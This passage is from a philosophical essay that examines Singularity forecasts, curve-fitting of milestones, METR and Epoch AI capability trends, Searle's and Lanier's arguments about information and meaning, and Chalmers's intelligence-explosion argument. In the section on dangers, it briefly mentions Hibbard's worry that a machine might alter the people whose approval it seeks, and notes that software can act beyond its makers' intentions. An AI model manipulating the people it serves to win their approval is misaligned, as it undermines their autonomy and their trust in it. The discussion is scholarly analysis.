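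Modis, who collected the data behind one version of the chart, acknowledges its weaknesses. Only twelve of his fifteen timelines were independent. One came without dates, so he added them himself, and another consisted of his own guesses. One source was an assignment a biology professor had posted online for a class. At the end of his chapter, he wonders whether there has been any acceleration at all. Someone had told him that Facebook was as important as the internet and should count as a milestone, and he asks whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, or whether anyone will in a thousand years. He concedes that fading memory alone could explain the whole pattern.

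Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, gave Modis's list the mathematical analysis that he thought Kurzweil had neglected. He converted the gaps between events into events per year and found that the best fit was a hyperbola rather than an exponential. The curve, 2.054/(2029 − t), where t is the year, fitted almost perfectly. It implies about one major change per century around 1829 and about one per millennium around the year 29.

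The fit is less impressive than it looks, because the invented list also fits a hyperbola exactly, 1.11/(present − t). With fading memory, we would therefore expect a close fit and a curve that reaches infinity soon after the list was compiled, and Modis compiled his around 2000. Korotayev also notes that his curve resembles the 1960 population formula and reaches infinity at nearly the same time. He takes this as a sign of a deep regularity, but by 2018 the population formula had been wrong for nearly two decades.

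His curve makes a testable prediction. The last milestone on the list, the internet and the human genome, is dated 1995. The formula puts the next one in about 2012 and two more by 2025, with the gaps between milestones shrinking to zero in 2029. Korotayev doesn't expect that to happen. He thinks the long acceleration will turn into a slowdown around 2029, in which case the curve gives a date for the slowdown and not for a Singularity.

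### Modis on ceilings

Modis himself is a sharp critic of Kurzweil. He argues that all natural growth follows S-curves, and that people mistake the early part of an S-curve for an exponential. By his calculation, the exponential is 15 percent above the S-curve once growth has reached 13 percent of its ceiling, and after that the two are hard to confuse. He concludes that the trends Kurzweil relies on will grow perhaps another seven- to fourteenfold, far too little for a Singularity.

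The arithmetic is correct, but it gives only a minimum for the ceiling. If a trend still looks exponential, it has probably covered less than 13 percent of the distance, so the ceiling is at least seven times higher than today's level and could be a million times higher. To get a maximum, Modis has to assume that a process can't seriously affect society until it has completed about a tenth of its growth. Computing is a counterexample, because computers were already running banks and airline bookings in 1990, and their power per dollar has increased by far more than fourteen times since then.

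Modis's own fits show how hard it is to locate a ceiling from early data. An S-curve fitted to world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off this century, while one fitted to the past two thousand years reaches a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people in about 2700. In *The Singularity Myth*, Modis (2005) had accused Kurzweil's camp of failing to estimate their uncertainties. He does estimate the uncertainty of the 1.75 trillion figure, at up to 75 percent either way, but that range is still too narrow to include the first curve's ceiling.

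He also wrongly predicted that internet use outside the United States and the European Union would rise from 18 percent to a ceiling of 33 percent in ten years, and then probably stall for a while. By 2022 about two thirds of the world's people were online. The United States and the EU have about a tenth of the world's population, so more than 60 percent of people elsewhere must have been online.

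The forecast of milestones in Modis's *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change* has held up better, at least by his own count. If change was growing exponentially, the next milestones after the internet were due in 2009, 2015 and 2018, and by 2022 there would be one every six days. If it was following an S-curve, the next would come in about 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Modis reports in a later paper that none of the early ones appeared. A sceptic can reply that some people would count the rise of machine learning after 2012, and that no agreed rule would exclude it. Modis also suggests that the 2033 milestone may be a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. That is only four years later than Kurzweil's date for human-level AI, so he and Kurzweil disagree mostly about what comes afterwards.

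Kurzweil replied to Modis in print that most of the examples are irrelevant. He argues that car accidents, AIDS cases and population are not information technologies, and that the number of people doing anything must level off sooner or later. He looks instead at calculations per second per dollar, which he says had kept growing for more than a century through several kinds of machine. He adds that software improves too. One planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

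I think most readers will find Vinge's reply harder to answer. He asks what level of computing and software is enough for superhuman intelligence, and whether progress will reach that level. If progress levels off only after passing it, the slowdown makes no difference. Modis would have to show that progress will level off sooner, and an S-curve can't show that because it doesn't measure how much computing power superhuman intelligence requires.

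### Growing dinosaurs and the year 1969

Lanier (2001) raised the same worry about trends more than a decade before Modis's chapter. In *Postscript Re*, he imagines a "Kurzweilosaurus" that notices dinosaurs keep getting bigger and predicts descendants tall enough to touch the moon. The growth was real, he says, but something stopped it, and evolution then took other directions instead of resuming it. He also suspects Kurzweil of choosing points to fit the curve. A pessimist, he says, could choose Sputnik, Apollo, the space shuttle and the failed Mars missions of the 1990s, and conclude that space exploration is dying out.

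Lanier's best example comes from his childhood. He recalls that in the 1960s social change seemed to be speeding up towards a climax. He lists the American Revolution, the Civil War, votes for women, the civil rights struggle and the anti-war movement, followed by women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. If we date the first five to 1776, 1861, 1920, 1955 and 1965, the gaps are 85, 59, 35 and 10 years. The curve seemed to be heading for a singularity of universal love in about 1969, when Lanier was nine. It didn't arrive, and he says many people of that generation were depressed about it for years.

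Kurzweil did not address the 1969 example. He answered the dinosaur example by saying that cheaper computing, unlike a bigger body, is always an advantage. To the charge that he chose his data points selectively, he replied that adding more machines to his charts made the trend clearer, and he asked whether Lanier really believed that some calculating device from 1901 could compete with one from 2001.

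This is a good answer for computing. Anyone can measure calculations per dollar for any machine, including machines Kurzweil left out, whereas a list of moral turning points depends on who writes it. But the answer does not defend the chart of milestones.

Kurzweil explains the long trend as a chain of S-curves. Suppose each technology makes computing a thousand times cheaper over twenty years and then stalls. If a successor is ready when the first technology stalls, computing gets a million times cheaper in forty years, and the switch barely shows on a chart. If the successor is twenty years late, the same improvement takes sixty years. Kurzweil counts five technologies so far, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and in 2001 he expected three-dimensional circuits to be the sixth.

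Modis objects that a chain of S-curves can itself form a larger S-curve. For example, the stable chemical elements were discovered in four waves over three centuries, after which hardly any were left to find. Kurzweil is too quick to call this objection irrelevant, because it concerns whether the chain will continue. His better reply is that he has estimated the limit from physics, and that it allows a further trillions-fold improvement. That would be plenty if engineers can find designs that get anywhere near the limit.

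A trend can also continue as predicted without having the predicted consequences. Lanier reports that in 1966 *Time* magazine predicted that by 2000 automation would free Americans from work and that each would receive a comfortable income in the post. Productivity kept rising exponentially, as the magazine had assumed, but people kept going to work. Kurzweil's own figures raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. In 2001 he put the doubling time at about one year for processors and six years for the productivity of programmers. Over thirty years, those rates would make processors about a billion times better and programmers 32 times more productive, so a forecast that depends on both can't be based on processor growth alone.

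### Measurements of AI in 2026

Two recent series measure what AI systems can do rather than the price of their chips. METR, a research group that tests AI models, gives them tasks and records how long skilled people need for the same work. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the length of task, measured in human time, that it completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The research institute Epoch AI combines results from many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Its report *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score had risen by about 15 points a year after April 2024, nearly twice as fast as before. Epoch AI's update (September 2026) put the rise at 14 points a year since September 2024.

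The objection to milestones does not apply to these series, because testers give old and new models the same tasks rather than relying on anyone's memory of which past events were important. The results could show a slowdown as easily as an acceleration. Someone still has to choose the tasks, and a different choice might give a different slope, but that choice doesn't favor later models merely because they are recent.

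Any date projected from these measurements depends on METR's doubling time, which varies with where the fit begins. The table shows how long it would take to get from 320 minutes to a working month of 167 hours, about five doublings.

| Data used | Doubling time | Time to a working month |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 1.2 years |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 1.8 years |
| Since 2019 | About 196 days | 2.7 years |

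An error in the starting point matters much less. In March 2026 METR corrected a modelling problem that had inflated recent time horizons, cutting them by up to 20 percent. The largest cut delays the projected date of a one-working-month horizon by only one to two months.

The doubling times are shorter in more recent data, which fits hyperbolic growth but also fits a single change of pace around 2024. The three periods overlap, so their doubling times are not independent measurements. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gave a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's stricter horizon, the task length at which models succeed 80 percent of the time. That is longer than 89 days, though the two measures are not quite the same.

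METR (May 2026) warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks, and the best models had already reached that length. Beyond it, a curve that is levelling off would be hard to distinguish from one that is rising sharply, so more data of the same kind won't show which is happening.

Epoch's index has no such barrier at present. Its steady rise of 14 points a year forms a straight line, but this doesn't show that AI is improving more slowly than exponentially, because a point on the index is not a fixed amount of anything, like a dollar or a calculation. If every ten points stood for a doubling of some underlying ability, the same straight line would describe exponential growth. The index can show a change of pace, and it shows one in 2024, with a fairly steady rate since.

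Popper's warning about hidden conditions also applies here. Both trends have depended on growing spending on chips and research, which could slow, while AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate them. METR's scale can be used to estimate when a model might complete a month of a programmer's work half the time. But neither scale defines the point at which machines exceed people at everything, so even if the trends continued perfectly, anyone using these charts to date the Singularity would first have to choose what level counts as reaching it.

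## Whether information exists without minds

Kurzweil charts calculations per second and assumes that a machine calculates whether or not anyone is there to understand the result. His larger story depends on the same assumption. Each of his six epochs stores and processes information in a new way, so information must have existed for billions of years before anyone could read it. Uploading depends on it too, because a copy of someone's pattern can be that person only if the pattern is really in the computer and not just in the programmer's interpretation of it.

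Lanier and the philosopher John Searle reject the assumption. They accept that chips keep getting faster and that computers do useful work, but they think nothing inside a computer means anything until a conscious being interprets it.

### Lanier's cybernetic totalism

The mathematician Norbert Wiener used the word "cybernetics" for a comparison between systems that steer themselves by feedback, such as a helmsman keeping a ship on course and a thermostat keeping a room warm. Lanier admires the comparison. His complaint about cybernetic totalists is that they treat it as the only way to understand the world, and these are the six beliefs he attributes to them:

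1. Patterns of information are the ultimate and best way to understand reality.
2. People are no more than such patterns.
3. Subjective experience doesn't exist, or is a side effect that doesn't matter.
4. Darwin's account of evolution, or something like it, is also the best account of all creativity and culture.
5. Moore's law, the steady doubling of the computing power that a dollar buys, will improve the quality of information systems as well as their speed and size.
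6. Biology and physics will merge with computer science, and computers will soon become so powerful, perhaps around 2020, that human life becomes impossible or changes beyond recognition.

Forecasts like Kurzweil's don't follow from the view of the world that Richard Dawkins and the philosopher Daniel Dennett have set out, though Lanier writes that they seem to follow inevitably. Someone could think that people are patterns of information and also that nobody will build a superhuman machine for a thousand years. Good's argument doesn't depend on the first three beliefs, because a machine could design a better machine even if people are much more than patterns.

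On the third belief, Lanier recalls debates in which Dennett called experience an illusion that arises because one part of the brain has to model the rest. Lanier answered that an illusion is itself an experience. Kurzweil accepted this objection. He calls consciousness the most important question about what exists, and says that a world of swirling matter with nobody to experience it "may as well not exist". He and Lanier therefore agree that experiences matter, but disagree about whether a computer could have them.

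Lanier disputes the first belief by arguing that nobody can measure what a computer does, or even establish that it is a computer, without knowing the culture it belongs to. He thinks Martians might not be able to tell a Macintosh from a space heater, since both take in electricity and give off heat.

Patient Martians might do better than Lanier thinks. In 1901 sponge divers recovered a lump of corroded bronze gears from an ancient shipwreck near the Greek island of Antikythera. Researchers later X-rayed the gears and counted their teeth. One wheel had 223, the number of lunar months after which eclipses repeat, and the researchers eventually worked out that the device had calculated the positions of the sun and moon. They discovered this function in the bronze rather than inventing it. Lanier could reply that they had fragments of Greek inscription and could see the same moon as the builders.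 A Martian without such clues might never learn what the gears were for.

Lanier repeated the claim in *You Are Not a Gadget*. He writes that without someone to experience it, a computer is only a warm mass of patterned silicon with current running through it, and that its bits need "a cultured person" to give them meaning. Lanier denies that this is solipsism, the belief that only one's own mind exists. He argues that guns are real in a way that computers are not, because a real bullet will kill you whatever you believe, while a virtual bullet doesn't exist unless someone recognizes it as a picture of a bullet.

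Lanier's examples separate pictures from physical effects, but computers can produce both. His bullet example works for a video game. Computers also guide cruise missiles, as Kurzweil noted in 2001 when he listed what they could already do. The bits in a guidance computer steer a real warhead, and would keep steering it even if everyone who could interpret them had died during the flight.

Elsewhere in the book Lanier calls information "alienated experience". He compares it to a brick on a ledge, which holds energy because someone lifted it there and releases that energy when it falls. In the same way, a person's experience goes into a letter or recording and comes out when somebody who shares enough of that person's culture reads or hears it. This describes letters well but tree rings poorly, because a forester can learn a tree's age from its rings although nobody put an experience into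 the tree.

### Searle's argument in steps

Searle gave the claim a stricter form in "I Married a Computer", a 1999 review of one of Kurzweil's books in The New York Review of Books. He divided the features of the world into two kinds. Mountains, molecules and gravity are observer-independent, because they exist whatever anyone thinks. Money, marriage and football games are observer-relative, because they exist only if conscious beings treat them as such. A banknote would have its chemical properties without us, but it is money only because we use it as money.

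Searle put computation in the second group. The programmers of Deep Blue, the chess computer, used symbols to represent pieces and moves. The same symbols could have represented baseball plays or dance steps, and the machine had no way to know which. Fifteen years later he made the same point with a pocket calculator, in a review that the blog post *Searle almost blows it on computational intelligence* (2017) quotes at length. When Searle adds 2 and 2, he is really adding. His calculator goes through a series of electrical states that amount to addition only because people can interpret them that way.

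By then he was applying the distinction to information. In his exchange with the philosopher Luciano Floridi in The New York Review of Books, he wrote that "all information is dependent on conscious minds". McGinn (2014), another philosopher, backed him and called the two kinds of information intrinsic and projected. Set out in full, Searle's argument is roughly this:

1. Every feature of the world either exists whatever anyone thinks or exists only because conscious beings treat something as having it.
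2. A conscious thought carries information in itself. When Searle thinks that Obama is president, nobody has to interpret the thought to make it about Obama.
3. Anything else that carries information, such as a book, a computer or a temperature gauge, does so only because conscious beings interpret it.
4. So all information depends on conscious minds.
5. Whatever depends on conscious minds can't be the basic material of the universe, or the thing that makes minds conscious.
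6. So information is neither of these.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3. In Preston's reconstruction, Searle argues for it on the grounds that scientists define computation as the manipulation of symbols, and that being a symbol is not a physical property. A physicist can measure that a wire is at five volts, but not that five volts stands for 1. Someone has to assign that role, so nobody could discover computation in an object the way a chemist discovers iron in it.

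If people may assign the roles however they like, almost anything will count as a computer. Searle claimed that his wall was running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern among its moving molecules has the same structure as the program. Lanier makes a similar point about minds in *Mindless Thought Experiments*. He begins with a thought experiment popular with AI enthusiasts, in which you replace your neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job, and then replace the chips with software. If you stay conscious throughout, your mind ends up as a series of numbers in a computer. Lanier then records the position of every raindrop in a storm as another series of numbers, and searches all possible computers of a certain size for one that would run those numbers as a program equivalent to your brain. By the same reasoning, your mind is now in the storm, as well as in the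 birth statistics and "the dimples of gummy bears".

The trouble with both examples is that the person choosing the interpretation has to supply the answers. A calculator that adds two single digits must get 100 sums right, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. After a storm, someone could match the movements of the raindrops to the steps of 2 + 2 = 4, but nobody could then use the storm to find 7 + 5. To get all 100 answers from the rain, the interpreter would have to work out the sums and build them into the matching. The calculator gives the answers because of how its parts affect one another, and would do so even if its buttons had no labels.

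Lanier partly foresees this. He moves on from raindrops to asteroids, which at least pull on each other, and says an alien might think the asteroids were acting and we were doing nothing. But he still finds his computer by searching for one that fits a record of what the asteroids have already done. He claims only that believers in conscious software disagree about where his series of examples goes wrong, and that this is a real problem for them. He doesn't claim to have shown where consciousness is.

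Philosophers disagree about Searle's version. Schweizer, in *Multiple Realization and the Computational Mind*, agrees with him that computation isn't intrinsic to physical systems, and thinks we interpret a device as computing when it suits our purposes. White argues that Searle's examples reveal something about the language of explanation but don't show that computation depends on an observer. The calculator example suggests a position between them, since people decide that a certain voltage stands for 1 but not how the circuit will respond to it.

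### Bits, tree rings and labels

People use "information" in at least three senses, and premise 3 is much more plausible for one of them than for the others.

The engineer Claude Shannon founded the mathematical theory of information in 1948, measuring information by how much a signal reduces uncertainty. Picking one of *n* equally likely possibilities takes log₂ *n* bits, so picking one of eight takes three bits, the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find it. Shannon wrote that the meaning of a message is "irrelevant to the engineering problem".

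Suppose foresters planted equal numbers of trees in each of the eight years from 1990 to 1997, and a storm brings one down at random. A clear count of the rings narrows the eight equally likely planting years to 1993, so it supplies three bits. If rot has blurred the rings and the count fits 1993 and 1994 equally well, it supplies two bits, and one bit of uncertainty remains. Shannon's measure gives the amount of information but not its subject. Learning which of eight equally likely raffle tickets won would also supply three bits.

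The second sense is natural correlation. Rings carry information about age because trees in such climates normally add one ring a year. Fred Dretske, an American philosopher, built a theory on such connections in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981). He held that a signal carries the information that something is true if the signal and the receiver's prior knowledge together make its probability 1, and the prior knowledge alone would not. In the example, the clear count raises the probability of 1993 from one in eight to 1. The blurred count raises it only to one in two, so it carries the information that the tree dates from 1993 or 1994, but not that it dates from 1993.

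Semantic information is the content of a message, and it can be false. Suppose a careless worker nailed a tag marked "1995" to the tree from 1993. The tag would still mean 1995, because people have agreed on how to use numerals and calendars. Tree rings can't be wrong in this way, because rings that didn't match the tree's age wouldn't carry information about its age.

| Sense | In the example | Does it need a mind? | Effect on Searle's argument |
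|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon information | Three bits, whatever the subject | Partly: the proportions of trees are facts, but someone chooses which differences to count | Weakens premise 3 a little |
| Natural correlation | The rings match the age | No | Contradicts premise 3, if a correlation counts as information |
| Semantic information | The tag says 1995, falsely | It seems so | Supports premise 3 |

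Searle had argued about the first sense in 2013 with two neuroscientists, Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi, who explain consciousness by a quantity they call integrated information. He objected that information in an unconscious system exists only relative to someone who attributes it to the system. Koch and Tononi replied that they had started from the same point. They accept that Shannon's measure describes a system from outside. They wanted a kind of information that needs no observer, so they define integrated information by the effects that a system's parts have on the system itself.

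Searle can reply that the match between a tree's rings and its age is real but becomes information only when someone takes an interest in it. The argument is then partly about the word "information". Chrysanthemums flower when the nights grow long enough, because long nights go with autumn. Whether or not we call this information, the plant uses the connection without a mind, and plants did so before anyone studied them.

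DNA determined which proteins a cell would make long before anyone could read DNA, so Kurzweil's epochs can describe the history of life as a growth in natural correlations and in what organisms do with them. He needs another argument to describe it as a growth in meaning, and Dretske tried to supply one. A state inside an animal correlates with many things, and Dretske thought that learning could determine which of them the state represents. The state could then also misrepresent that thing. If he was right, the states of a machine that learns might have meaning without anyone assigning it to them. Philosophers still disagree about whether meaning can come from correlation in this way.

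### Floridi on food and timetables

Floridi attacks premise 1, the division into two kinds. In his letter to the *Review*, he points out that whether something is food depends on both the substance and the animal that eats it. But it isn't a matter of opinion, because sand never counts as food. He says semantic information, such as a train timetable, is a relation of the same kind, because it needs the right sort of message and the right sort of receiver. Asking whether such information is relative or absolute is like asking which of two countries contains the border between them. His *Singularitarians, AItheists, and Why the Problem with Artificial Intelligence is H.A.L.* lists observer-relative versus observer-independent among the dichotomies that philosophers love too much.

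Searle's published answer doesn't address the point about food. He focuses on a sentence from Floridi's book, "what is real is informational and what is informational is real", and asks whether Floridi still believes it. Floridi had written in his letter that he doesn't know whether the world itself is informational, only that our way of conceiving it is. Searle calls this trivial, since conceiving of the world accurately always means having information about it.

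He could also have answered the food example. Clover is food for a rabbit whether or not anybody thinks so, and Searle's own list of observer-independent features includes gravitational attraction, which is a relation between two bodies. So a relation can be observer-independent, and it is observer-relative only if one of the things related has to be a conscious being that treats the other in a certain way. The timetable example therefore depends on whether the timetable's receiver has to be conscious, and the comparison with food doesn't settle that.

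Floridi's view also gives Kurzweil little support. Floridi writes in his letter that digital systems can't think or know, and that they outperform us in more and more tasks "despite being no cleverer than a toaster".

### The Chinese Room and the neurons

In his best-known argument, from 1980, Searle imagines himself locked in a room. He knows no Chinese. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses an English rule book to work out which Chinese characters to pass back. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he understands none of the Chinese. A computer also follows rules for handling symbols, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding. His 1999 review adds a Chess Room, in which a man who doesn't know chess wins games by following a similar rule book.

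Kurzweil replied in a letter to The New York Review of Books that the man is only one part of the system, like a computer's central processor, and that the understanding is spread over the whole program and the billions of notes he would have to make. "I understand English, but none of my neurons do," he wrote. In a longer reply, which Angelica (2001) excerpted in an email, he argued that Searle's reasoning would imply that the human brain has no understanding either.

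The neurons do show that a whole can understand something when none of its parts does. Searle answered that he wasn't reasoning from the part to the whole. He said the man fails to understand because nothing connects the symbols (syntax) to their meanings (semantics), and that the rest of the system has no such connection either. He had answered this reply in 1980 by supposing that the man memorizes the rule book and does all the work in his head. The man is then the entire system, and he still doesn't know what the characters mean.

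A neuron receives chemical signals, but nothing in the chemicals themselves determines what the signals mean. Searle believes that brains produce understanding through specific biological processes, but he admits that nobody knows how. If we don't know what supplies the meaning in a brain, it is hard to be sure that a computer lacks it. Searle can reply that we know from our own case that brains produce understanding, while we have no such evidence about computers. This gives us a reason to doubt that computers understand, but it doesn't prove that they can't.

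Kurzweil also accused Searle of arguing in a circle by assuming that the man doesn't understand because "he is just a computer". The Chess Room passage contains those words, but Searle's argument doesn't need them, because anyone who has tried to read an unfamiliar script knows that matching shapes isn't reading. In 2001 Kurzweil made the same complaint about Lanier, and repeated the roboticist Rodney Brooks's description of Lanier as "a closet Searlean". He asked whether Lanier would feel empathy for neurons, given that computers could already imitate a cluster of them accurately, and at what point between one neuron and a whole brain he would stop.

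The complaint is fair to the extent that Lanier doesn't prove that computers lack experience. He acknowledges this in the manifesto, where he calls the decision to leave computers outside his "circle of empathy" a matter of faith, supported by practical and political reasons. Kurzweil asks where Lanier can stop on the way from neuron to computer, but the raindrops leave Kurzweil with the same problem on the way from computer to weather.

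Searle and Kurzweil also disagree about what it means to copy a brain. Searle argued that a perfect computer simulation of a stomach couldn't digest a pizza, and that a simulated brain wouldn't be conscious for the same reason. Kurzweil answered that an artificial stomach could digest the pizza, and that he meant "functionally equivalent" copies of the brain, not simulations. Searle replied that the phrase was ambiguous, because his calculator is equivalent to him at producing answers but not at producing the conscious thoughts that go with arithmetic.

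Kurzweil wrote in 1999 that a competent questioner would quickly expose anything that didn't really understand human language. Language models now hold long conversations on almost any subject, so either they understand language or Kurzweil was wrong about how easily people can tell. Searle assumed from the start that the answers would be perfect, so these conversations don't affect his argument, and no future improvement in the answers could count against it either.

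### What a machine can do without meaning

If Searle is right, his argument undermines uploading more than any other part of the Singularity story. If a dead woman were uploaded to an ordinary computer, the program would manipulate symbols that mean something to its programmers and her friends, but it would not be her. Searle had no objection in principle to an artificial brain with different chemistry from ours, provided it had the same power to cause consciousness, just as an artificial heart has the power to pump blood. Someone might therefore survive the gradual replacement of her neurons by such parts. But Searle pointed out that anyone who relies on this possibility has given up Kurzweil's claim that "we will be software, not hardware", because the hardware now matters.

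Kurzweil's awakening universe has a similar problem. If intelligence fills the galaxies with computing matter and none of it is conscious, there will be rapid electrical changes but nobody to interpret them. Kurzweil could hardly call that waking up, since he thinks a universe without experience might as well not exist. His sixth epoch therefore requires conscious machines, or conscious people among the machines, and more calculations per second can't guarantee either.

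Searle also wrote in 2014 that superintelligent computers rising up to kill us are "not a real danger", because they have no intelligence, motivation or agency in the literal sense. The Hedgehog Review's *John Searle and the Threat of Artificial Intelligence* (2014) quotes him as accepting that a conscious person could program robots to kill everyone in sight. He thought it unrealistic that computers would set out to do it from their own beliefs and desires. *The Emperor of Strong AI Has No Clothes* (Braga and Logan, 2017) quotes a contributor to a book on thinking machines who similarly says that we have little to fear from silicon because it needs humans to make its processing meaningful.

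Hibbard (2014), in *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*, replied that the danger lies in what machines do, whether or not they are conscious. Searle's own examples support this main point. He had admitted that nobody cares whether a computer that flies planes or drives cars is conscious, and such computers can obviously kill people. Hibbard also lists dangers that need no malice. A machine might alter the people whose approval it is trying to win, or people competing with one another might use powerful machines carelessly. Hibbard is a little unfair on one point, because Searle's remark that behaviour is irrelevant if the inner processes are wrong was about how to build an artificial brain, not how to keep people safe.

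Knight Capital, an American trading firm, provides a test. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Its engineers had reused an old flag, a setting the software checked on each order, to switch on a new feature. They forgot to install the new program on one of eight servers, where the flag still switched on trading code the firm had abandoned years earlier. That server sent millions of orders to the stock market. Before trading opened, Knight's computers had sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, and nobody acted on them.

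To the engineers, the flag stood for the new feature, but their interpretation had no effect on the eighth server, whose circuits and old code determined its response. Searle can fairly say that money is observer-relative, so the loss required a society of conscious people who treat certain records as dollars, though none of them had to be reading the orders when the server sent them.

A computer program can damage machinery even when the people watching misinterpret what is happening. Stuxnet, a computer worm that security researchers discovered in 2010, changed the speed of centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant until some of them broke, while the operators' screens went on showing normal readings. The damage to the rotors exists independently of any observer, as a mountain does.

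Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Consciousness and Language* describes Searle's own rule that a causal explanation must cite real features of the world, which observer-relative information is not. By this rule, when a computer drives a centrifuge, the cause is the voltages rather than the information, and voltages need no interpreter. If meaning has no causal role inside a machine, then lacking meaning can't make the machine harmless.

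People wrote both programs, so neither case shows a machine forming a purpose of its own. Searle could say that any goal in a computer comes from its makers. But Knight's engineers didn't want the orders their server sent, so a machine can act on instructions in ways its programmers never intended. Whether a much more capable machine would do so on a larger scale depends on how it works and who can stop it. In his 1999 review, Searle agreed to assume, for the sake of argument, that computers will do everything Kurzweil says, and objected only to the idea that they would be conscious. On that assumption, computers could design better machines whether or not they understood what they were doing.

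## Whether the forecast can be argued for without the story

Advocates can answer the charge of storytelling by stating the forecast as an argument with premises rather than as a prophecy. The philosopher David Chalmers did this in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010), so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

### From AI to AI++

Chalmers uses three terms. AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

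1. People will build AI within centuries, unless something Chalmers calls a defeater prevents it.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow within decades, again barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow within decades, on the same condition.
4. So, barring defeaters, AI++ will exist within a few centuries.

The time limits are deliberately cautious, since many advocates expect human-level AI within decades. Chalmers thought that forecasters who extrapolated hardware trends had misidentified the bottleneck, which was finding the right software. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI before about 2040, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

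A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a lack of interest or a deliberate ban. Chalmers avoids defining it as anything that prevents superintelligence, because his conclusion would then be the tautology that superintelligence will come unless something prevents it. If people turn out not to be clever enough to build AI, that makes the first premise false rather than counting as a defeater.

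His main support for the first premise is that the brain is a machine, made of parts that obey physical laws. He expects that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour, and that simulation would be AI. He measures intelligence by behaviour alone, so Searle's objections don't apply. He adds that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan ahead, should be able to do it faster. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012) he gave this second argument less weight, because two commentators, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, had pointed out that even if intelligence evolves on only one planet in a trillion, everyone who wonders about it lives on such a planet. Our own existence is therefore poor evidence that intelligence is easy to produce.

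The step from AI to AI+ requires what Chalmers calls an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having babies produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because, as he points out, better sex would not make the babies geniuses. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Machine learning looks more promising, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or extend the training. Developers have repeatedly improved the leading AI systems of the 2020s, which came from machine learning, in both ways. That supports the premise, but it doesn't show that machine learning will surpass the best humans at everything, as it has at chess and Go.

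Doubts about the premises of such an argument also carry over to its conclusion. A reader who thinks each of the three premises is 80 percent likely, given the ones before it, should think the conclusion about 51 percent likely. If the reader also sees a 30 percent chance that a defeater will intervene, the probability of AI++ falls to about 36 percent. Chalmers doesn't claim certainty, and in his reply he argues that even a 1 percent chance of a singularity within a century would be reason enough for a hundred people to think hard about it.

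The likelihood of a defeater depends mostly on politics. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) criticises forecasters who assume that nothing outside the technology will interfere. He cites a model of AI reaching the Singularity by improving itself, which rests on the stated assumption of "no external disruptions" apart from limited resources. Jedlička expects the approach of powerful AI to provoke movements, countermovements and perhaps major social conflict, any of which could redirect the technology. Chalmers can accept this, because he thought the most likely obstacle was that people would lack the will to build such machines or would actively prevent it. But when he asked cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy, they doubted that the government would stop the research, since a foreign power might then build the machines first.

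This argument doesn't rely on Kurzweil's epochs or on a curve that reaches infinity, and Chalmers leaves open whether the outcome would be good or bad. But he recalls in his reply that when he first came across the term "singularity", in 1997, he was fascinated by the idea that all of human history might converge on a single point, and he was a little disappointed when later writers made less of it. That story may help explain why he took up the subject, but it isn't one of his premises.

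### Whether better machines keep making better machines

The step from AI+ to AI++ is Good's intelligence explosion. It depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, which holds that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose the human designers score 1 on some scale of intelligence, the first AI+ scores 10 percent higher, and AI++ begins at 100. The table shows the level of intelligence under three assumptions about later gains.

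| Gain in each generation | After 5 generations | After 49 generations | Reaches 100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 1.61 | 107 | Yes, at the 49th |
| 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on | 1.25 | 1.55 | Only after more than ten billion billion generations |
| 10%, 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on | 1.21 | 1.21 | Never |

In all three rows, every machine designs a better machine. There is an explosion only in the first.

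The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that a series of shrinking improvements can reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines each step as having at least a fixed size. That answers the logical objection, but he still has to show that real machines would keep improving by that much. As evidence, he compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person, whose brain is only moderately less able but who invents nothing of importance. This evidence is thin, because Turing had other mathematicians' work to build on, and a comparison between two people can't show how returns would change over fifty generations of machines.

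Lanier suggested a reason for diminishing returns ten years before Chalmers's paper. In every example he knew, the parts of a system that can change quickly can't change very much. Germs adapt to a new drug within a few years, but they would take a very long time to evolve into owls. A programmer could write a small web program in an afternoon, but it would be much like others of its kind, and the operating system underneath hardly changed. If AI works this way, machines might quickly make all the easy improvements to their software and then wait years for a new chip factory. Lanier offered this only as a possibility. He also wrote that if the Singularity scenarios have any credibility, the most important question about the future of mankind is whether software is unwieldy by nature or only through human error.

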